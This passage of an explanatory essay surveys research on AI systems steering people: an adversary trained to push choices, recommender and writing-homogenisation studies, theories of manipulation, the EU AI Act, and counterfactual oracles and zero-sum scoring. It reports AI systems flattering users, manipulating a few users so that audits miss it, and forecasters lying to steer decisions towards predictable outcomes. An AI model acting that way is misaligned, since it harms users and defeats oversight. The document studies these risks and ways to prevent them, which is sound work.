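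Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a model of human choice to push people towards an option selected in advance. In the main experiment, people repeatedly picked the left or right square on a screen, one of which was the target. They saw a smiling face if they had won a reward and a sad face if they hadn't. Before each choice, a program called the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it could not favour the target by giving it more rewards.

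The researchers built the adversary in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network to predict people's next choices, using records of 484 people who had done a similar task.
2. They trained the adversary against this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the network chose the target.
3. They used the adversary on 157 new people, while the network followed each person's choices and kept the adversary informed.

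The new participants chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. In simulation, the adversary tended to place rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when she was unlikely to choose that one. Her choices of the target would therefore be rewarded much more often than her choices of the other square, although both squares had the same number of rewards.

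The network had learned from people whom nobody was trying to influence, so ordinary records of behaviour can be enough to plan how to steer people. The network also overestimated the size of the effect, choosing the target 76.4% of the time. A planner that relies on a model of people may likewise overestimate how much it can influence them.

Dezfouli and colleagues measured how often people chose the target, which isn't the same as how predictable they were. If each person had chosen the target with a fixed probability of 70%, the entropy of a choice would have fallen from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, a small reduction for such a large shift in behaviour. The adversary was also trying to produce a particular choice, and would have received no reward for making people reliably pick the other square. The researchers report that the same approach worked in a task that tests people's ability to hold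 back a response and in a game where players exchange money. In the game, one version of the adversary pushed players towards a fair outcome.

### Do recommenders narrow what people consume?

Field experiments on recommenders mostly measure the variety of what people consume, which is only a rough guide to predictability. For example, a listener who plays four podcasts in strict rotation is as easy to predict as one who plays a single podcast.

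*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz et al., 2020) reports an experiment on about 900,000 Spotify users in 17 countries. Some received podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to, while others saw podcasts popular with people of similar age and background. Personalisation increased podcast listening by 28.9% and reduced the variety in each person's listening by 11.5%. Across all users, however, variety rose by 6%, because people's listening differed more from one another's.

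That combination could make people easier to forecast for a platform that knows who they are. Suppose two listeners each choose comedy half the time and news the other half, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each choice. If personalisation leads one to choose comedy 90% of the time and the other to choose news just as often, total demand is unchanged, but the uncertainty about each known listener falls to 0.469 bits per choice. The Spotify experiment did not test whether forecasts improved, and its recommendations were designed to increase listening.

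*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) reports an experiment at a large North American retailer that compared shoppers who saw "customers also bought" recommendations with shoppers who saw none. Recommendations concentrated total sales on fewer products, but individual shoppers' purchases could stay as varied or become more varied. This differs from the previous experiment's result but doesn't contradict it, because that experiment changed the kind of recommendation, while this one added recommendations where there had been none. A recommender that shows everyone the same popular items can also introduce each shopper to something new.

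Some people narrow their consumption even without following recommendations. *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (Nguyen et al., 2014) followed users of the film site MovieLens and found that the site's recommendations became slightly less varied over time. Users who followed the recommendations narrowed their consumption less than those who ignored them. Because users chose whether to follow the recommendations, the two groups may have differed from the start.

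Effects on opinions have been harder to find. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu et al., 2025) reports four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a YouTube-like site with real videos and either politically balanced or slanted recommendations. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on people's policy views. The exposure was too brief to rule out slow change over years, but the result counts against the assumption in the simulations of polarisation that a recommender can easily change people's politics.

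### Do people write and think more alike?

Language models could make people's writing more regular by giving everyone the same suggestions. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as food and festivals, with or without suggestions from a model. The suggestions made the Indian and American texts more alike, mainly by moving the Indian participants towards American ways of writing.

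An earlier experiment suggests that the text a model contributes can account for this kind of effect. Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write essays alone, with a basic language model, or with a version trained on human feedback. Only the version trained on feedback made the essays significantly more alike, and people's own sentences stayed just as varied. The finished essays would have been more predictable even though the writers' own habits had not changed.

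There is some evidence that people's own language also changes. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) analysed recordings of academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers used words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that a model had helped to write. An increase in a few words is also weak evidence that speech as a whole has become easier to predict.

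Other studies found the opposite. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze et al., 2025), more than 800 people suggested unusual uses for everyday objects after reading earlier suggestions. When many of those suggestions came from a language model, the participants' ideas became more varied as a group, though no more creative individually. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players. After programs began to beat the best human players, professionals made better decisions and more often played moves nobody had tried before. The players were learning from a system trained to win, and it showed them that unfamiliar moves could work.

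Feedback between people and AI can also shift judgment. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether the faces in a group looked more sad or more happy on average. The groups were balanced, but people answered "more sad" about 53% of the time. An AI system trained on those answers exaggerated the bias, answering "more sad" about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the system's judgments went from giving that answer about 50% of the time to about 56%. People who saw other people's answers showed no such drift, and many participants underestimated how much the AI had affected them. Working with an accurate system improved people's judgment.

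This experiment is the clearest demonstration of the full loop, in which a model learns a regularity from people, strengthens it and passes it on. It made people only slightly more predictable, since moving from 50% to 56% lowers the entropy of an answer by about 0.01 bits. A bias of that size could still matter in a hospital or a court, so a test for predictability alone could miss harmful influence.

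### Permanent surnames

Governments had reasons to make people easier to identify long before computers. The political scientist James C. Scott describes one case in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname. A man might be known by his trade, his father's name or the hill he lived on, and this description was usually not passed on to his children. His neighbours knew whom it meant, but a tax collector from elsewhere did not.

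An official could identify people by asking their neighbours, but the neighbours might mislead him because he wanted to tax or conscript them too. Fixed, inherited names let him identify people without the neighbours' help. In the terms used for forecasting systems, the state replaced learning with steering by changing how people were named so that its records would work.

Surnames spread first where the state had the most reach. When Florence tried to record its inhabitants and their wealth in 1427, about a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. Tuscans understood the purpose of this attempt, and Scott says it failed largely because they resisted it. Some of the poorest and most remote families took surnames only in the seventeenth century.

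Cato Unbound's *Coordination vs. Coercion* (2010) argues that compulsion was the distinctive feature of such projects, because people also adopt standards voluntarily when they find them useful. The same distinction applies to software, where a person who chooses a recurring train booking and a person whose app sells only recurring bookings may leave identical records.

Surnames are only a loose precedent for making people predictable. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* lists them as a push towards "legibility and predictability", but they mainly provide legibility. They help an official find a man and link his records from one year to the next, but don't make his behaviour more regular. Better records may still improve a forecast of tax revenue. Scott's account of German forestry is closer to steering in the full sense. Foresters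 who wanted to forecast timber yields replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, all of the same age, which were much easier to count. Yields were good for nearly a century, and then the soil and the trees deteriorated.

People can also respond to measurement by becoming harder to measure. France once taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, as a simple guide to their size. Peasants then built houses with as few openings as possible, which made the count a worse guide to size. The lack of air and light harmed their health for generations.

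### The missing measurement

None of these studies shows that a deployed system made its users more predictable because its objective rewarded predictability. The studies that rewarded steadiness used simulated partners and office workers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how well a model predicted real people, but the researchers chose the interventions. The field experiments on recommenders used real systems, but those systems were built to increase listening or sales, and the researchers measured variety instead of forecasting error.

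Researchers can measure predictability itself. Song and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, used the phone records of tens of thousands of people to estimate that the best possible algorithm could correctly forecast where a person would be next about 93% of the time. Their method accounts for the order of visits as well as their frequency, so it would correctly count a strict rotation between places as predictable. A platform could apply a similar method to its users' choices before and after changing its recommender.

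To test whether this objective makes people more predictable, a platform would need to randomly assign users to two versions of the same system, one selected for low forecasting error after deployment and the other for something unrelated, such as users' later satisfaction. An independent forecaster, trained on the same amount of data from each group, would then predict what users did in a part of the service that neither version controlled. If the two groups were equally predictable at the start but the first was easier to forecast in this test, the objective would have changed the people as well as the forecasts. Platforms already run randomised tests on this scale, but an outside researcher would need their cooperation, because only the platform can decide what its system is selected for.

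## Modelling people and manipulating them

A platform's experiment could show that its users had become easier to predict without showing that anyone had manipulated them. People also become more predictable when they give up drinking, for example. Whether such a change wrongs someone depends on how it happened and what she thinks of it, and a forecasting score doesn't measure either of these.

### One model, several uses

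Modelling a person means representing her well enough to predict what she will do. The representation can be a list of past purchases or a large neural network, and it need not include her reasons.

In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) notes that Facebook called the report misleading and said the features were not for targeting advertisements. Suppose a model could detect these feelings correctly 90% of the time. A helpline could use it to offer a girl a call, a charity could use it to send her an article on why exam results matter less than she fears, and a cosmetics firm could use it to advertise to her when she feels ugly. The model would be equally accurate in each case, and a more accurate one would help all three organisations.

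A firm can also manipulate people with hardly any model of them. For example, a shopping site can show every visitor a false countdown to the end of a sale without using any information about them. Susser and colleagues say that targeting makes manipulation worse, but that untargeted tricks still count. How accurately a system models people therefore doesn't show whether it manipulates them.

### Three accounts of manipulation

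Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. Susser and colleagues use the example of a car dealer who wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that summer shoppers stay out longer, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff can consider what she says and decline. If she threatens to fire anyone who refuses, she coerces them. They have only one acceptable option, but they understand their situation and decide for themselves to give in. If she has no power to fire anyone, she has manipulated them, because the threat works only if they misunderstand their options.

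Susser and colleagues define manipulation as *hidden influence* on someone's decisions, which the manipulator means to keep hidden. In their account, it usually exploits a weakness, such as a guilty conscience or a common error in reasoning. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that nobody knows everything that influences her, and asks whether a graphic warning on a cigarette packet must also explain the psychology of disgust. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on dependable assumptions. A smoker assumes that health officials want her to quit, so the warning isn't a hidden influence if they do. The same warning would be a hidden influence if the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials to push smokers towards alcohol.

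The standard counterexample is an open guilt trip. In a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip. She can see what he is doing, yet most people would call it manipulative. Susser and colleagues deny that it is, arguing that he coerced her if she couldn't resist, and that otherwise she just acted on a bad reason. They say the same about friends who parade martinis in front of someone who is trying not to drink. This reply preserves the definition, but it implies that tempting someone with a drink they can't resist is coercion, as threatening them with a gun is.

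Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on the victim. If a customer sees through a salesman's trick, she hasn't been manipulated. That seems to give her a duty to be alert, and it encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining firms. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by also defining *manipulative practices* as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A regulator could ban those without asking who fell for them. Another of Klenk's cases is harder for their account. An online marketer, who knows exactly how targeting works, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She had no plans for children and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts.

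Robert Noggle proposed a different account in 1996. He held that beliefs ought to be true, desires ought to be for things we have reason to want, and emotions ought to suit the situation. Manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Noggle wrote and revised in March 2026, gives the example of Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. The account doesn't require manipulation to be secret, so it covers an open attempt to make someone feel undeserved guilt. It doesn't cover the father in Barnhill's example, because he thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty.

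Susser and colleagues object that people can also manipulate someone into a better decision. Suppose a woman's friends secretly plan to stop her drinking, and post true articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them. She decides not to drink and agrees that this is wise, but she would feel manipulated if she found out about the plan. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a husband who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he cooked. He doesn't need her to believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate. Another case is a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins votes with good arguments for protecting it.

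Noggle replies to the problem of pressure with a broader theory, published in 2025, in which manipulation works by inducing a *mistake*. The mistake can be a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or it can be acting against one's own better judgement, which he thinks is how nagging and emotional blackmail succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it remains to be seen whether this theory will convince people. The case of the cook's wife is difficult for it, because if she thinks the cook means his threat, her better judgement may be to eat the bad lunch. The case of the politician is less of a problem, since a defender can deny that giving voters good reasons manipulates them.

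In Klenk's account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has to do so. He first called this carelessness, but called it *indifference* in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because a manipulator may plan with great care. In the later version, the influence needs a function, such as keeping viewers on a site, but nobody has to intend it. On this view, a "watch next" feature that selects whatever keeps people watching is manipulative because revealing reasons plays no part in the selection.

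The obvious counterexamples to Klenk's account are innocent acts, such as a parent distracting a toddler instead of reasoning with them, or a cafeteria manager putting the salad at eye level because that sells salad. Klenk accepts that both are manipulation and replies that manipulation is often permissible, at least with small children. This reply is consistent, but it leaves open which cases are wrong, which is what a regulator or a user wants to know. Klenk also acknowledges the risk of classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative. The risk is considerable because training usually selects for a score. An AI tutor trained to raise exam marks may give excellent explanations, but it is indifferent in Klenk's sense if it would have used a meaningless trick that raised marks just as much.

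| Case | Hidden influence | Falling short of an ideal (1996) | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends secretly post true articles to stop her drinking | Yes | No | No, if they chose the articles to show her reasons |
| A father openly induces guilt that he thinks is fitting | No | No | Yes |
| A politician gives good arguments for a cause she doesn't care about | Arguably | No | Yes |
| A feed ranks posts by predicted clicks | Only if someone meant to hide the influence | Only if someone meant to induce a fault | Yes |

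The last row matters most for the worry about steering, because the first two accounts depend on there being a manipulator with intentions. A feed that has learned to make its users angry may not involve one.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies manipulation that no designer intended. It describes four features, or axes, that a definition of manipulation could include, but doesn't offer a definition itself.

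A system may have an incentive to influence people but never learn to act on it. It can also become manipulative without such an incentive, as when a language model picks up manipulative habits by imitating novels and web pages that contain them. Carroll and colleagues therefore recommend examining the whole training process, including the data, as well as the objective.

*Intent* separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They don't claim that the system has a mind, and they hold designers responsible either way. Under one formal definition they discuss, roughly, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them by its own goals and model of the world. An investigator can't apply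 this definition without knowing the goals and the model. A chess program might have both written out in its code, but in a language model any such goals would be spread through billions of parameters. The system might also use different concepts from people, so its internal calculations could have the effect of planning to change someone's mood without containing anything that corresponds to a mood.

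An investigator could look at behaviour instead. Carroll and colleagues suggest borrowing a test from *Discovering Agents*, which asks whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Suppose a feed shows angry posts because anger brings people back to the app more often. Engineers could put the feed in a simulation where anger no longer has this effect. A system that plans ahead and detects the change would drop the angry posts. A system with fixed habits would keep showing them unless the engineers retrained it in the simulation. The second system's training responded to the effect on users, although the finished system doesn't. The result therefore doesn't seem accidental, even though it also seems wrong to say that the system intends to anger anyone.

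Leaving intent out of the definition causes other problems. A system that tries actions at random will occasionally do something covert and harmful that also raises its reward, and even one such action would count as manipulation.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation, so they agree with Susser and colleagues about guilt trips. Covertness is hard to measure because people may be wrong about what a system does, and asking them whether it changed their behaviour encourages them to say yes. It is also unclear what a person would need to know for the influence not to be covert. Someone may know that an algorithm chooses her videos without knowing what it was trained to achieve.

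*Harm* is the axis that depends most on values. Making organ donation opt-out instead of opt-in greatly increases registrations, partly because changing the default takes effort. Some call this beneficial manipulation, and others say it harms people by overriding their deliberation. Susser and colleagues argue that the main harm is the loss of autonomy, which is the ability to act for reasons one recognises as one's own. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that empirical tests are needed to establish whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

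Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation so that they don't have to judge whether it is harmful. Carroll and colleagues give the counterexample of a system that learns which order of maths exercises helps pupils most. The system has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

### Four tests

Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, identifying what makes an influence objectionable matters more than agreeing on a definition of manipulation. Someone judging a particular system could do this by asking four questions.

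**Did the person change because the change raised the score?** This test concerns what the score selected for, so it applies to a trained system whether or not the system has intentions. To answer it, engineers could compare the system with one whose score gives no credit for changing people, as Farquhar and colleagues did in simulation. The test misses manipulation that no score selected, such as a sales script that a dishonest manager wrote by hand or a trick that a language model copied from a novel. It also counts good teaching as manipulation whenever the teacher's pay depends on results.

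**Would the influence still work if it were disclosed?** If an influence works only while the person misunderstands it, it probably works by misleading her. The test misses open pressure, such as the guilt trip, and influences that still work when she understands them, such as the advertisements for baby products. It can also wrongly flag harmless surprises, such as luring a friend to her own birthday party, which requires keeping the reason secret.

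One test is whether the person endorses the change, both beforehand and afterwards. It uses her own standards, but she may be unable to judge a change she hasn't experienced, and the change may have altered her standards by the time she looks back.

**Can she refuse the influence or reverse it?** This test protects people even when nobody can agree about the other three. But an influence can remove someone's wish to leave without preventing them from leaving, and some good changes, such as learning to read, are permanent.

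| Case | Did the change raise the score? | Does it survive disclosure? | Does she endorse it? | Can she refuse or reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tutor | Yes | Yes | Usually, before and after | She can stop, but not unlearn |
| Default pension | Yes, if the employer wanted more people to enrol | Mostly | Depends on her finances | Yes, while opting out is easy |
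| Recommender that narrows tastes | Depends on the training | Unclear | Often only afterwards | She can leave, but her old tastes may not return |
| Assistant that flatters | Yes, if trained on approval | Seldom | At the time, but seldom beforehand | Yes, but she sees less reason to |

People take umbrellas when a forecast predicts rain, but the umbrellas don't affect whether it rains, so the forecaster gains no accuracy by influencing people. If a company scored its weather app on visits, it could benefit from influencing them, because exaggerated storm warnings might bring them back more often.

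The first test can't be decisive, because it doesn't separate the tutor from the flattering assistant. Both scores rise because the person has changed. But the pupil came to the tutor for this change, and the lessons still work when she knows their purpose. The test is more useful as a reason to look closely at *what* has changed. A tutor scored on its pass rate could raise that rate by teaching the subject or by persuading weaker pupils to take an easier exam.

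With the pension, an employer enrols every new worker who doesn't opt out. Defenders of this default need a better defence than that the employer has to choose some default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument about nudges with the example of a passenger on a crowded train, who can't avoid bumping into people but isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The fourth test can supply a better defence. Disclosing the default won't remove much of its effect, because a worker still has to fill in a form to opt out. The defence therefore depends on how short the form is and whether she gets her money back. A worker with expensive debts may have good reason to opt out, and an employer that knew this could ask about debts before enrolling anyone.

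The recommender is the hardest case. A woman who used to watch films from many countries now watches only crime dramas, and says she is happy. Nobody can tell from her viewing history whether training favoured narrowing her tastes or the narrowing was only a side effect. She can leave the platform, but if she no longer remembers what else she enjoyed, her earlier tastes may not return. The platform could help by letting her reset its model of her and by showing her a record of her earlier choices.

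The flattering assistant does worst. Suppose a man shows it a weak business plan and it calls the plan brilliant. The praise would mean nothing to him if he knew that the assistant praises every plan. He would probably have said yes if it had first asked whether he wanted an honest opinion. He can still ask someone else, but the praise gives him less reason to.

### Why approval afterwards is weak evidence

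People often approve of changes they have undergone, and sometimes they are right to. But the influence that changed them can also produce their approval.

Suppose half the changes a recommender causes are good for its users by some standard we trust, and that users later approve of 90% of the good ones. If they approve of only 20% of the bad ones, a change they approve of has a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, chance of being good. But if the recommender also makes people content with whatever it has done, they might approve of 85% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved change is good is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.85), or 51%, so approval is almost no evidence that a change was good.

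What people say afterwards still matters, because education also changes the standards by which people judge it. Someone who has learned to enjoy opera can hear things in it that she couldn't before, and her earlier indifference was partly ignorance. If only prior approval counted, a system could never introduce anyone to something she didn't already know she wanted. A person's later approval counts for more if she gives it after some time away from the system, to someone other than the company, knowing how the change came about. If the company trained the system on that approval, it would no longer be good evidence, because the system would be rewarded for making people content.

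Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people both before and after a system may have changed them. For example, Facebook could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of how their habits have changed. The researchers point out that platforms have a conflict of interest, because some users would ask to use the product less.

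### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis cannot separate welcome changes in users' preferences from unwelcome ones. Previously proposed remedies, such as penalising a recommender when its users change differently from how they would under random recommendations, do not account for users who like the way a recommender has changed them. Designers therefore have to find out which preferences people want to have.

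A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone may have a guilty pleasure, such as a film she enjoys but wishes she didn't, or may dislike exercise and also dislike being that way. Ashton and Franklin distinguish such attitudes from wishes about one's future preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to start liking them because he feels he is missing out, whereas a person with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it. People also care about *how* their preferences change. They usually welcome changes that come from seeking out knowledge and experience, but resent the same changes if someone else engineered them without permission.

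Ashton and Franklin propose that if a recommender could predict how an item would affect a user's preferences, it should ask her before showing the item, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred. If it has inferred a taste for 1970s musicals from one evening's viewing, she could say that this is wrong.

The strongest argument for the proposal is that meta-preferences change more slowly than ordinary preferences. The sight of a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it probably won't change her wish to be healthy. The system also couldn't have influenced a wish she recorded before using it. If she said in January that she wanted to keep watching films from many countries, and by June she watches only crime dramas, the platform has a good reason to ask her about it. It shouldn't simply enforce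 the January answer, because she may have changed her mind.

Meta-preferences don't solve the problem, though. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with their full consent. They don't know how easy that would be. Adding preferences about meta-preferences would only recreate the problem one level up. Meaningful consent also requires an accurate forecast of how each item will change the user, and a system that can make such forecasts has what it would need to manipulate her. A request for consent also influences people, since its wording and default answer affect what they choose.

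### Where the law and the laboratories draw the line

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which Parliament and Council adopted in 2024, bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since February 2025. It covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only when three further conditions hold:

- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
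- It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. This ban, too, applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

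The Act therefore combines something close to the hidden-influence account with a high threshold for harm. It refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but distorting behaviour can be either their aim or their effect, and the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, say that the provider need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 go further and discuss systems that learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for example because training on human feedback rewarded them. The recitals also say that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

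Under these conditions, the recommender that narrows someone's tastes is probably legal. It would be hard to identify a particular decision it distorted, and harder to show that watching too many crime dramas is a significant harm. The article doesn't list making people more predictable as a harm. An assistant that encouraged a man to stop taking essential medicine, because he gave higher ratings to replies that agreed with him, would be much closer to what the ban covers.

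Proving a case may be difficult even where the law applies. Carroll and colleagues describe an argument by the legal scholar Lauren Willis. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would have understood an advertisement, but that question makes little sense if a system composed the advertisement for one person at one moment of her day. The firm may also have produced so many versions that it can't tell afterwards which one she saw. Legal systems also differ on whether manipulation has to be intentional. In financial markets, the United States requires intent but the United Kingdom does not.

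AI companies have written their own rules, mostly as instructions to their models. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. It should treat it as a warning sign if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling her about, which is a version of the disclosure test. Anthropic judges a user's reliance on Claude by whether she would endorse it on reflection.

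The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, for example through psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. A separate rule forbids flattery. The separation makes sense because a model can learn to flatter people from training on their ratings without having an agenda in any ordinary sense.

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a dangerous capability. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The manipulation threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm at scale. A system that slightly narrowed the tastes of a billion people would probably not reach it.

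The instructions from Anthropic and OpenAI describe how a model should behave in conversation, and a company can check whether the model follows them by reading its conversations. This check can easily miss behaviour that the model has learned to show to only a few people. If a model misbehaved with only 2% of users, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to do, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of missing all of those users.

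## Objectives that do not reward steering people

Reading a system's conversations can reveal manipulation only after training has produced it. Developers can instead choose an objective that doesn't reward influencing people. Most proposals of this kind score the system on a situation it can't influence, such as a week in which nobody read its forecast. Most of their difficulties come from having to create or imagine that situation.

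### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*.

1. Someone asks a question with a measurable answer, such as the chance of a petrol shortage next week, and the oracle chooses its answer.
2. With a small probability, an *erasure* happens. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.
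3. Otherwise, the oracle scores zero and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle's reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the outcome, o is the answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Only erased answers count, and an answer that nobody reads can't change the outcome. Honesty therefore earns the best expected score again.

In the petrol town, the chance of a shortage was 10% plus 0.8 times the announced forecast. Suppose it is 10% when the agency announces nothing. The oracle's best answer is then 10%, and it gains nothing by answering 0% or 100%. But once the agency publishes "10%", the chance rises to 18%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast raised a company's profit, so a company that would otherwise have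 made 6 made 7.8 when the published forecast was 6. The network's error fell to zero on unpublished forecasts but not on published ones.

This gap can be useful when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants to use the answer to prevent them.

The main drawback is that the oracle learns only from erasures. If the agency erases one forecast in 20, it gets two or three scored forecasts a year, and the town has no forecast in those weeks. Someone must also find the real answer to each erased question. For example, doctors must try a treatment to learn whether it works, even when nobody has seen the oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the oracle's planning model. Users then lose no answers, but the answers are only as good as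 that model.

The agency must also not replace an erased forecast. If it asked a second oracle and published that answer, the first oracle would be scored on what happened in a town that had read a forecast. With two identical oracles, the only accurate answer would be 50% again, and if the oracles could coordinate, they would score best by both saying 0% or both saying 100%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also require each question to be a separate episode. A published forecast of 100% might lead people to hoard petrol for months, which would make later shortages easier to predict, even in weeks when the agency erases the forecast. A training process that selected oracles by their yearly scores could therefore favour those whose forecasts cause hoarding.

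Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This limits how the oracle can affect its readers, but it can still be rewarded for a self-fulfilling answer because people always read what it chooses. They advise against using it for questions where naming an unlikely outcome could make that outcome likely.

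### Making forecasters compete

People often need to know what will happen if they do act. They can ask for a conditional forecast for each option, but the forecaster may then gain by lying about the options they don't choose, as the petrol agency could by causing a rush. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to a clinic. Treatment 1 works for 50% of patients and treatment 2 for 25%, and the clinic uses whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster has an average log loss of 1 bit, because the clinic uses treatment 1. If the forecaster says that treatment 1 works for only 20%, the clinic switches to treatment 2 and the loss falls to 0.81 bits, but more patients stay ill.

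Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if there is only one forecaster and the clinic always follows the best forecast. Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and scores each on the others' average loss minus its own. If the clinic switches to a more predictable treatment, every forecaster's loss falls, so these differences stay the same and no forecaster gains.

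The clinic also needs a rule for when forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, it believes the most favourable forecast for each treatment. Suppose forecaster B is honest.

| Forecaster A's report | Treatment used | A's loss | B's loss | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 works for 20% | 1 | 1.32 | 1.00 | −0.32 |
| Treatment 2 works for 90% | 2 | 2.53 | 0.81 | −1.72 |

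If both forecasters said 20% for treatment 1, the clinic would use the wrong treatment, but either of them could then gain 0.32 bits by telling the truth.

Hudson proves that this holds generally when all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In any equilibrium, where no forecaster could gain by changing its own report, the clinic uses the best treatment and the forecasts for it are honest. No other kind of rule that treats outcomes alike has this property, so Hudson concludes that such honesty is very unlikely to arise by accident. Forecasts for the unused treatments can still be somewhat wrong. The clinic can fix this by sometimes choosing at random among the treatments it finds acceptable, without ever having to try one it considers dangerous.

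Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to push the simulated user towards predictable actions. They became accurate about the actions she took but worse at forecasting overall, and her results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and her results kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed the steering behaviour from models that had already learned it.

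The assumption that everyone knows the same facts matters a lot. Suppose A has seen test results that B hasn't. A knows that treatment 1 would work for 60% of patients and treatment 2 for none, while B estimates 40% for treatment 1 and 45% for treatment 2. If A is honest, the clinic uses treatment 1 and A beats B by 0.12 bits on average. But A could report only 40% for treatment 1. The most favourable forecasts would then be 40% for treatment 1 and 45% for treatment 2, so the clinic would use treatment 2, which always fails. Because A forecast this correctly, A would beat B by 0.86 bits. Hudson leaves unequal information to future work. He considers it less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model, and his simulations, which used slightly different forecasts from one model, produced no dishonesty.

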